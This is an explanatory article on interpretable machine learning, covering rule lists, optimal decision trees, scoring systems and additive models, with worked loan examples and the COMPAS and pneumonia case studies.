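# Explanations built into training: transparent, hybrid and explanation-producing models

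## What it means to build an explanation into a model

A machine-learning model turns an input into an answer using a procedure that a computer has worked out from examples, rather than one a programmer wrote. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and courts use them to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person can see the input and the output but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other, because it is too large or its owner keeps it secret. Size alone is enough to make a model a black box. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture.

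Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to give people that path, or at least a usable account of it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, while an integrated explanation comes from the model's own structure or training.

Building the explanation into the model is the older idea. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for programs that would solve problems by working on statements in a formal language, which people could understand and adapt. Expert systems took the same approach, but lost favour in the 1990s because much of what experts know is implicit and hard to program. Today's integrated explanations differ from those systems because the readable part is produced by training rather than written by hand.

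### Models, objectives and penalties

An invented loan applicant has three late payments, debts of 45% of income and six years in the same job. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO includes the number of late payments and the debt ratio among its inputs, and that it gave interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted inputs.

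A lender has records of past applicants and knows which of them repaid. Training searches many candidate models for one whose answers fit those records. The number used to compare candidates is called the training objective. The simplest objective is the average error on the records, and the search selects the candidate with the lowest value.

Nothing in the average error favours a model that a person can read. A designer who wants one can admit only readable candidates to the search, or can add a penalty, a term that worsens the objective of any candidate with an unwanted property. If the candidates are lists of if-then rules and the unwanted property is length, the objective becomes:

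error + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much a rule must improve accuracy to be included. Suppose that a list of 4 rules misjudges 12% of past applicants, while a list of 20 rules misjudges 11%. With λ at 0.005, the short list totals 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 and the long one 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.21, so the search keeps the short list. With λ at 0.0005, the same records give totals of 0.122 and 0.120, so the search keeps the long list.

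Neural networks, the large models behind most current AI, need a different kind of search. For each of the network's numbers, the computer calculates which small change would lower the objective, then makes all those changes and repeats the process many times. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can't be adjusted in such small steps, because an applicant either passes a threshold or does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) starts from this mismatch, arguing that trees work well when somebody has already defined the inputs but cannot learn end to end inside a network. This is a large part of why researchers went beyond trees and rule lists and tried to give networks explanations of their own.

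### Explaining afterwards and explaining from within

The post-hoc method LIME works from outside the black box, without changing it. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data (with two late payments instead of three, say, or debts of 50% of income), runs each copy through the black box, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the explanation, and they describe how the black box behaves for applicants similar to this one.

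The weighted sum is a separate model from the black box, so it gives the applicant only an approximate explanation. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that the explaining model often processes the input differently from the original and can therefore miss concepts the original has learned. To fix this, the paper proposes changing either the predictor's structure or its training objective.

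Either change also affects the model's answers. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), when the part that predicts and the part that explains are trained together, the explainer influences what the predictor learns, which no post-hoc tool can do. The same work notes that if adding an explainer makes the network much worse at its task, a designer may do better with the ordinary network and a post-hoc method. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes a common belief that one must choose between transparent models that perform worse and opaque models with untrustworthy explanations, but the size of that performance gap is disputed.

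The same format of explanation can be built into a model or fitted to it afterwards. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems that both end in a decision tree. Coppens and colleagues trained a neural network to play a Super Mario game, then fitted a tree to the finished network's behaviour. Roth and colleagues used a tree throughout training, adding a split only where the expected reward was high enough. The first tree is post-hoc because it only approximates the network that chose the moves. In the second system, the tree itself makes the decisions, so there is no separate network for it to misrepresent.

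### Three levels of transparency

A model can be open to inspection in some respects but not others, so the term "transparent" needs more care than it usually gets. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the answer. A list of four rules for deciding loans easily meets this standard. But Lipton argues that rule lists, trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that the standard can apply either to the model's total size or to the calculation needed for one answer. A tree might contain ten thousand questions but use only a dozen for any one applicant,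 so a person could easily trace that applicant's result without being able to hold the whole tree in mind.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as "debts above 40% of income" does. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, even short ones. Parts with a clear meaning can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the weight alone doesn't reliably show whether vaccination raises or lowers the risk.

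Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such proof for deep networks. Schwalbe and Finzel rank algorithmic transparency as the weakest level. This ranking is reasonable because knowing that training will reach a solution does not help the loan applicant understand it. Lipton adds that human beings have none of the three properties, yet people are often content to accept their decisions.

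### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Transparency is a property of the model. The explanation itself has to be faithful, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what determined the answer. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant because of a postcode, then prints "refused because of three late payments". Most people would find this explanation convincing, but it is false, and an applicant who responded by paying every bill on time for a year would gain nothing. The lender could instead hand over every number in the network. Gilpin and colleagues point out that such a printout is always available and complete, but it would not convince anyone.

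Testing explanations on people does not measure how faithful those explanations are to the model. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a warning from Bernease Herman that human judges strongly prefer simple descriptions, so a designer who relies on their ratings may build a persuasive system instead of a transparent one. Gilpin and colleagues go further and call it unethical to increase people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot understand. When European rules were about to promise a right to explanation, Lipton asked how anyone would prove that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

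An integrated explanation has an obvious advantage here, but the advantage is not automatic. Gilpin and colleagues describe a network that answers questions about pictures, points to the relevant region and generates a sentence justifying the answer. Both kinds of explanation scored well for user trust and quality. But the network generates them after it has produced the answer, and bases them on that answer. The sentences may therefore not describe what led to the answer, even though the explainer is part of the model and was trained to explain.

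### Three forms and a test to tell them apart

How much an integrated explanation guarantees depends on its form, and the forms differ in what a person can read before the model receives any input.

A purely transparent model is its own explanation. A lender that uses a short rule list, for example, can print the list before it decides any applications. One rule applies to an applicant with three late payments, and a different rule may apply to the next applicant, but the lender has no further explanation to produce for either. The explanation cannot be unfaithful to the model because the two are the same, though it can still be too long to follow or rest on a bad rule.

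A person can read one part of a hybrid model, the same part for every input, but the rest is opaque. Some hybrids divide the inputs between the two parts. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* studies a design in which a gate sends each input either to a readable component or to a black box, and the share sent to the readable component measures how transparent the whole model is. A lender might use a printed rule to refuse anyone with three or more late payments and debts above 40% of income, which would settle the invented applicant's case, and leave less clear-cut applicants to a network. Other hybrids divide the steps of each decision. A network might read bank statements and estimate whether the applicant has a steady income, and a printed rule would then turn that estimate into a decision. In both designs, the readable part accurately shows its own work, but it doesn't explain how the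 black box judged the remaining applicants or how the network arrived at "steady income".

An explanation-producing model is a network that generates a new explanation for each input along with its answer, so there is no explanation to read in advance. For the loan applicant, the explanation might be a set of weights with most of the weight on the late payments, a selection that includes the debt ratio and the late payments but not the job, or a sentence. The next applicant's explanation need not be consistent with the first. Faithfulness depends on how closely the design ties the explanation to the answer. If the network computes its answer from the selected facts alone, the other facts cannot affect the answer at that stage. If it generates a sentence separately, the sentence may have very little to do with how the network reached its answer.

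| Form | Where the explanation sits | What in training creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure transparent model | It is the whole model | A search among readable candidates only, often with a penalty on length |
| Hybrid model | In a fixed readable part, beside an opaque part or after it | A structure that reserves some cases or the last steps for the readable part, which training then fills in |
| Explanation-producing model | In a fresh output for each input: weights, a selection or text | Joint training of answer and explanation, with penalties or human-written examples to shape the explanation |

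Researchers have not agreed on how best to ensure that explanation-producing models give faithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists models that output a prediction and an explanation together among several emerging lines of work, alongside models designed to make faithfulness easy to measure and models optimised until their explanations become faithful. A model that generates explanations could in principle also use the other two approaches.

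### How the surveys divide the field

This three-way division draws on several surveys that do not quite agree. Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić (2018), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed explanation methods for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer. They attributed the field's growth partly to the need for a stated rationale in healthcare and finance. Brčić later worked on the survey by Krajna and colleagues, which describes two distinctions that surveys commonly make. The first is scope, or whether an explanation covers a single decision or the whole model. The second is timing. Intrinsic models become interpretable during training, through limits on their complexity, while post-hoc methods are applied afterwards. Timing separates integrated from post-hoc explanations but does not divide the integrated ones further.

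The explanation-producing form comes from Gilpin and colleagues, who sort explanations of deep networks by what they explain: how the network processes data, how it represents data internally, or, for networks built to explain themselves, the network's own behaviour. In this last group they put attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input; disentangled representations, in which each internal dimension stands for one meaningful factor; and generated explanations, such as sentences. Attention fits the group less well because nobody trains it to inform people, but they include it because its weights show which information passes through the network.

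Schwalbe and Finzel, who compared more than 50 earlier surveys, come closest to the full scheme. They distinguish intrinsically interpretable models, blended models that set transparent parts into opaque ones, self-explaining models that produce an additional output explaining each prediction, and post-hoc methods. The first three classes correspond roughly to pure transparent, hybrid and explanation-producing models. The terms vary more than the classes do; *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, for instance, uses "hybrid" for the whole trend towards building explanations in, not only for models that combine a readable part with an opaque one.

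Some designs are hard to classify. Schwalbe and Finzel count prototype networks as self-explaining. Such a network compares patches of a new image with stored patches from its training images, and might identify a sparrow by a beak that looks like the beaks of earlier sparrows. The similarity scores are new for each image, but a person can inspect the stored patches before any image arrives, so the network is a hybrid by the test of what a person can read in advance. Schwalbe and Finzel also count semantic bottlenecks as self-explaining. These are networks with a middle layer in which each dimension stands for a named concept. They are harder still to classify, because the list of concepts is fixed, the concepts' values are new for every input, and the part that turns those values into an answer may itself be a neural network. Designers can even add the layer to a trained network and then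 train the connections around it, which makes the distinction between integrated and post-hoc explanations less clear too.

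## Rule lists, decision trees and scoring systems

Rule lists, decision trees and scoring systems are the simplest purely transparent models. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides it. In a decision tree, a series of questions leads to a leaf, an end point that holds the answer. A scoring system adds up points for the facts of a case and compares the total with a threshold. Anyone can read a short model of any of these types, but finding one that is also accurate is hard because the number of possible models is enormous.

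### What an extra rule costs

The objective from the previous section, the share of errors plus λ times the number of rules, also works for trees, with λ multiplied by the number of leaves instead.

With 100 past loans and a λ of 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 12 loans has a total penalty of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. A list of six rules that misclassifies 10 loans has a total penalty of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so the search keeps the shorter list even though it makes two more mistakes. The three extra rules would have been worth including only if they corrected more than three errors.

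The winning list might look like this:

- If the applicant has three or more late payments and debts above 40% of income, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has spent less than a year in the job and has debts above 30% of income, refuse.
- Otherwise, if debts are above 60% of income, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

The last line is a default, which doesn't count towards the length. The loan applicant from the previous section, with three late payments, debts of 45% of income and six years in the same job, meets the first condition, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant can see from the list that the six years made no difference, and that with two late payments instead of three they would have passed all three rules and got the loan.

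### Why the best tree is hard to find

Trees are usually built greedily. CART, a widely cited method from 1984, starts at the top, tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the people who repaid from those who didn't. It then does the same within each of the two groups, and never changes an earlier question.

This can go badly wrong when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose salaried applicants repay long loans but default on short ones, seasonal workers do the opposite, and the lender has 25 records of each of the four combinations. Splitting the records by type of income alone leaves 25 repayers and 25 defaulters on each side, and so does splitting them by loan length. Neither split looks useful on its own, but making one after the other sorts all 100 people correctly. If people who applied online happen to have repaid slightly more often than the rest,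 CART splits on that first. A tree limited to two successive splits then has only one left, and it gets about half the cases wrong.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that such data exist for any limit on depth (the number of questions in a row). On real data, the earlier comparisons they cite found an average gap of only one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, though the gap reached ten on some data sets. Greedy trees also tend to be larger than the optimal tree, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), and the extra size is a drawback in a model that people are supposed to read.

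The alternative is to compare whole trees. With only 20 yes-or-no facts and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, a count that *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 260 years. There is probably no shortcut that always works, because Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest showed in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete (cited in *Proper decision trees*, 2025). No known method for such problems is sure to keep its running time manageable as the problem grows. Exact methods rely on real data being easier than the worst case.

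### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), an exact method for rule lists. CORELS works on yes-or-no facts, so debts of 45% become a "yes" to "debts above 40%". A preparatory step combines these facts into candidate conditions, such as "three or more late payments and debts above 40%". For each condition, CORELS uses the majority outcome among the cases the condition catches, so it only has to choose which conditions to include and in what order.

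With 122 conditions, there are still about 25 billion possible ordered lists of five. CORELS builds lists from the top, starting with an empty list and adding one condition at a time. A prefix is the opening part of a list, without its default.

The method depends on the first matching rule deciding the prediction for each loan. If a prefix misclassifies a loan, later rules cannot correct the mistake, and adding them only increases the length penalty. The share of all loans that the prefix misclassifies, plus λ times its length, is therefore a lower bound on the penalized error of every list that begins with it. Suppose the best list so far has a penalized error of 0.15, and a two-rule prefix misclassifies 14 of the 100 loans. Its lower bound is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, so CORELS discards the prefix and every list that begins with it. With 122 conditions, that eliminates 120 lists of three rules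 and 14,280 lists of four without evaluating them.

CORELS can prune slightly further. A two-rule prefix with 12 errors has a lower bound of 0.14, which is below the current best list's 0.15. But any extension adds at least one more rule, with a penalty of 0.01, so the longer lists can at best tie with the current best list, and CORELS drops them as well.

Several other bounds shrink the search:

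- Every rule in an optimal list must catch at least a share λ of the cases. Deleting a rule saves λ, and the new errors can't outnumber the cases that the rule caught.
- When two prefixes contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better order.
- If two applicants have identical facts but only one of them repaid, every possible list misjudges one of the two. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the lower bound.

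Angelino and colleagues switched these devices off one at a time to see how much each contributed. On criminal records from Florida, the complete method finished in about a minute on average. Without the bound for identical records, it was still running after two hours and had used about 250 gigabytes of memory when they stopped it. On police records from New York, removing the check on reordered prefixes had the largest effect, making the search more than 68 times slower.

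The search ends when no prefix is left to extend. By then CORELS has either evaluated or ruled out every list, so it can certify the best one as optimal. The certificate holds only for the training records, conditions and value of λ used in the search, and it does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

CORELS spends most of its running time proving that its list is optimal. On the New York records, with 46 conditions and the length penalty λ set to 0.04, the run took 0.61 seconds and produced a list of two rules. At 0.01 it took 70 seconds and produced three rules. At 0.0025 the best list had between six and ten rules, and CORELS found it after 56 seconds on average but needed about 1,600 seconds to prove it optimal. The length penalty therefore keeps the search feasible as well as the list readable. HybridCORELS, from *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapts the same search to lists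 that leave some cases to a black box.

### The COMPAS rule list

COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, and Angelino and colleagues argue that its users implicitly assumed no transparent model would be accurate enough. They tested the assumption on records that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, covering people in Broward County, Florida, who received a score in 2013 and 2014. After removing incomplete records they had 6,907 people, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. They trained CORELS ten times with λ at 0.005, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. Seven of the ten runs gave this list or a reordering of it:

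- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Over the ten tests, the lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two points from one test to the next, so the two are best treated as equally accurate. Yet COMPAS needs the answers to more than 130 questions, while the list needs only three facts. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior convictions, it found the same two-rule list in all ten runs, again with accuracy comparable to COMPAS's.

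The comparison measures COMPAS at only one cut-off. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the comparison treats 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, as ProPublica had done. Neither model is very good, given that predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54% of the time.

The list also shares the problem that made COMPAS notorious, wrongly flagging Black defendants more often than white ones. But critics can see that it uses only age, sex and criminal record. Even when Angelino and colleagues offered race as an input, no optimal list used it. Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had more past crimes on record, 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues claim only that a model's fairness is much easier to argue about when everyone can read the model, not that their lists are fair.

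The other three runs produced a fourth rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior convictions. The two lists therefore make opposite predictions for a 24-year-old with two convictions, only because each was trained on a different nine tenths of the records. Both lists come with a certificate of optimality. Near-ties like this are common, and researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that do almost as well as the best one.

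### From lists to trees

GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), published in 2020, applies the same idea to trees and adds a penalty of λ for each leaf. It grew out of OSDT, a 2019 method. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa (2026) credits OSDT with making a search for provably optimal trees practical.

Because a tree branches, GOSDT works on subproblems, each consisting of a group of records and the number of further questions that can be used to split them. Babbar and colleagues describe the bounds that start the search. The tree can always end in a leaf at that point, so the lowest possible objective is at most that leaf's errors plus λ. If the records are split instead, there are at least two leaves, so the objective is at least 2λ.

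Suppose 30 of the 100 past applicants defaulted. A single leaf that approves everyone has an objective value of 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31, while any tree with a question in it has a value of at least 0.02. The search narrows this range by trying questions. If a split on late payments gives two leaves with 14 errors in total, the best tree has a value of at most 0.16. If the search then shows that every tree beginning with years in the job has a value of at least 0.17, GOSDT can permanently rule out that opening question without finding the best tree that begins with it.

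GOSDT also stores its results. Asking about late payments and then debts picks out the same group of people as asking in the reverse order, so GOSDT solves the problem for that group once and reuses the answer. When the upper and lower bounds for the full set of records meet, the tree is optimal.

Computation time still grows very quickly with depth and the number of facts. In a test reported in *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations* (2025), GOSDT took nearly 200 seconds at a depth of six, while a method built on CART took less than a second.

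### Giving up part of the proof for speed

Recent work gets most of the benefit of optimal trees with much less computation. Babbar and colleagues observed that greedy choices do most of their harm near the top of a tree. Near the leaves, few records are left to separate and few questions are left to ask, so a greedy choice is usually close to the best one. Their method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions for the top levels only, assuming that a greedy method will fill in the rest. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, finds the best first question under the same assumption and repeats the procedure in each of the two resulting groups.

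For trees of depth five that predict bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one in most cases, with similar results on new data. The difference is larger in theory. With 100 yes-or-no facts and a depth of five, an exact search may face 320 billion subproblems in the worst case, while LicketySPLIT needs on the order of 250,000 steps per record. But SPLIT and LicketySPLIT cannot certify that the finished tree is the best possible one.

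*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) reduces the data instead. It runs STreeD, another exact tree search, on only 20 facts at a time. A random forest, a large collection of trees used here only to rank the facts, chooses the first 20. With so few facts, many records become identical, so the method merges them into single weighted records. It finds the best tree for those 20 facts, keeps the facts that tree used, replaces the rest with new candidates and searches again. Each round can be exact for its own 20 facts, but the method has no guarantee that it has chosen the right facts.

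They tested this method, Adaptive STreeD, on five data sets with between 10,459 and 786,363 records and between 230 and 758 yes-or-no facts, allowing ten minutes per run. The median times were:

| Maximum depth | STreeD, all facts | Adaptive STreeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 607 seconds (time limit) | 18 seconds |
| 5 | no tree found | 42 seconds |
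| 6 | no tree found | 95 seconds |
| 7 | no tree found | 224 seconds |

Up to depth four, where both methods returned trees, their accuracy on new cases differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. So computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a tree that someone will read, provided the user does not need a proof.

### Points in place of rules

A scoring system lets facts offset each other, which the loan list above doesn't do. The lender might use this one and refuse anybody with a total of 3 or more:

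| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Three or more late payments | +3 |
| Debts above 40% of income | +2 |
| Five or more years in the same job | −2 |

The applicant scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and is refused. This time the years in the job count. With debts below 40%, the total would be 1 and the lender would approve the loan.

The traditional way to produce such a table is to fit an ordinary weighted sum and round the weights, which can lose information. Three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they outweigh a fact with a weight of 1. Angelino and colleagues examined a rule that Sharad Goel and colleagues had built to help New York police decide whom to search for weapons. Goel's team started from a model with 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to whole numbers. A suspicious object earned 3 points, a suspicious bulge 1 and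 the sights and sounds of criminal activity 1.

An officer can do that sum in the street, but the total only runs from 0 to 5, so there are very few thresholds to choose from. With a threshold of 1, police would have searched more than 30% of the people in the records, and with 2 or more they would have found less than a quarter of the weapons. The CORELS lists for the same records had three to six rules and found at least 40% of the weapons on average while searching well under 25% of the people. Angelino and colleagues point out that a points rule would need larger or fractional weights to get results between those of thresholds 1 and 2, so the problem is the coarse rounding more than the use of points.

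SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Models), by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, avoids rounding by searching among small whole numbers from the start. Its objective is again the share of errors plus a charge, this time for each fact that earns points. RiskSLIM, by the same researchers, produces a probability instead of a yes or no. It replaces the count of errors with a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened, and converts the total into a risk with a fixed formula. For the table above, the formula might be:

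risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total))

A total of 1 then means a risk of 12%, a total of 3 means 50%, and a total of 5 means 88%. SLIM and RiskSLIM can prove that a table is optimal, but this becomes slow as the number of facts grows. FasterRisk, a later method, first looks for good models with a few fractional weights, then scales the weights up and rounds them in a way that limits how much rounding worsens the model. Like SPLIT, it gains speed by not proving that its result is optimal.

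### Where short models stop working

CORELS and GOSDT need yes-or-no facts, so somebody has to decide where to cut a number such as the debt ratio. If the only cuts allowed are at 30% and 50%, no list can draw the line at 40%, yet the certificate for the resulting list will still be valid. Babbar and colleagues note that cutting halfway between every two neighbouring values in the records loses nothing, while coarser ranges can exclude the best tree. But finer cuts produce more facts. When Tu and Fan allowed up to 100 ranges per number, the ten original inputs of one credit data set became 375 yes-or-no facts. Other methods also need the cuts made in advance, including DL8.5 and FLOW, two optimal-tree methods that run alongside GOSDT in the comparison in *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026). Some exact methods choose the cuts themselves, but *Anytime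 Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* puts their practical limit at a depth of three or four.

Deeper trees are harder for both the reader and the computer to handle. Each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a full tree has 16 leaves at depth four and 1,024 at depth ten. Schwalbe and Finzel include this limit in their definition of an interpretable model, which is no longer self-explanatory once its structure is too complex for its user. Deeper trees also may not predict better. In Tu and Fan's tests, accuracy on new cases peaked at depth three for two data sets, four for another two and five for the last, although deeper trees kept fitting the training records more closely.

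Penalizing length does not make rules understandable when the inputs are raw images or text. A grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 40,000 brightness values. A person could apply the rule "if pixel 20,317 is darker than 0.4, answer sparrow" by hand, but could not check it against what they know about sparrows, and moving the bird slightly to the left may change the answer. Single words are only a little better, since a rule that looks for "late" in a bank's letter treats "never late" and "always late" alike. The rule list for the loan applicant worked because someone had already turned a bank history into a count of late payments. Similarly, something has to turn a photograph's pixels into facts like "black wing" before a short rule list can be useful.

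## Additive models

The scoring system in the previous section gives an applicant 3 points for three late payments and the same 3 points for nine. A generalised additive model (GAM) still adds up one number per fact, but it takes each number from a curve, which can climb steadily, level off or jump. For the loan applicant, the sum has this form:

score = constant + f₁(late payments) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years in the job)

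Each f is a curve that training has fitted to the lender's records. Suppose the constant is −1.0 and the curves stand at 1.2 for three late payments, 0.5 for debts of 45% of income and −0.4 for six years in the job. The score is then:

−1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3

A fixed formula, the link function, turns the score into a probability. In this example the formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives a default risk of about 57%. If the first curve has a value of 0.6 at two late payments, the same applicant with one fewer late payment would score −0.3, a risk of about 43%.

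Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress in *Neural Additive Models* that these curves describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. Anyone with the three curves and a calculator could check the applicant's result. The drawback is that the effect of one fact cannot depend on another. In the earlier example, loan length had opposite effects on salaried and seasonal workers. An additive model would fit two flat curves to those records and give everybody a risk of 50%.

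### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

Early GAMs used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. In 2012 Yin Lou and colleagues proposed building the curves from small decision trees instead, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025). Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released a fast version of that approach, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). "Boosting" means building a model out of many small corrections.

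Training starts by dividing each numerical fact into ranges, which stay fixed from then on, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025). Every applicant gets the same initial score, the logarithm of the odds of default in the records. If 27 in 100 past applicants defaulted, that score is about −1.0, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 27%. The computer then calculates the gap between each person's outcome and the prediction, which is 0.73 for a person who defaulted and −0.27 for a person who repaid.

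Next, a small tree predicts these gaps from the late payments alone. Suppose it separates out the people with three or more late payments, half of whom defaulted, and their average gap is 0.23. The computer multiplies this gap by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result, 0.0023, to their scores. It then recalculates the gaps, grows a tree on the debt ratio alone and another on the years in the job, and returns to the late payments.

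This goes on for thousands of rounds. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to ground movement in earthquakes, gives 5,000 as an example. At the end, the computer adds up all the trees for each fact. If 5,000 trees use only late payments, their sum also depends only on late payments and can be drawn as a single curve.

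In ordinary boosting, each tree can use whichever facts help most. A tree that used late payments and debts together would make corrections that belong to neither curve, so *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes limiting each tree to one fact as the way to keep the model additive. The low learning rate keeps the first fact's curve from absorbing every pattern that fact shares with later ones in the rotation. But the rotation makes the model longer, because an EBM keeps a curve for every fact, including useless ones that ordinary boosting could leave out.

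Once the single curves are finished, the EBM can add a few terms for pairs of facts, which would let it handle the seasonal workers. A quick test ranks all the pairs, and the software uses the top ten by default, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). The software also trains these terms in rotation. Each term is a table that people can view as a heat map, with one fact along each axis and colour showing the contribution.

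### One small network for each curve

Neural additive models learn each curve with a small neural network that receives only one input. Agarwal and colleagues train all the networks together, so an error in their summed output adjusts every curve. Each network is as opaque inside as any other neural network, but this doesn't matter much, because a graph of its output against its single input shows everything it can do.

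Ordinary networks tend to smooth over sudden jumps. To show this, Agarwal and colleagues placed 100 points along a line and gave each a random probability. A standard network with 1,024 units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. They designed a unit that uses e^w in place of the weight w, so that a small change in w can make a slope very steep. Zhang and colleagues report that, in later work, standard units seemed to do better in practice.

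Agarwal and colleagues found neural additive models about as accurate as EBMs, so the main reason to use them is that a designer can put one inside a larger neural network and train the two together, which is not possible with trees. Modelling pairs takes a lot of computation, though, because each pair needs its own network and 100 facts form 4,950 pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds a layer that selects facts during training to reduce the number of pairs. *SCAN* (2026) looks for interactions among three or more facts without listing the candidates in advance, but a term that depends on four facts no longer fits on a graph, so the model loses some readability.

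### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-learning system in the same project learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent high-risk patients home.

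The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data set has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 3,956 features per patient, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

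They measured accuracy by AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
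| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On pneumonia, the best and worst models differ by less than 0.02. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model with pairs comes close to those networks too.

### Reading and editing the asthma curve

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single facts about the patient and ten for pairs of facts. Because asthma has its own graph, it is easy to see that the model has wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues describe correcting this by deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

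Such edits are possible because the model makes its predictions by adding separate curves to a constant. Each curve averages zero over the training patients and the constant reflects the overall death rate, so deleting a curve removes its contribution without biasing the remaining predictions. A neural network has no equivalent part to delete, because it uses the same weights for asthma and all the other inputs.

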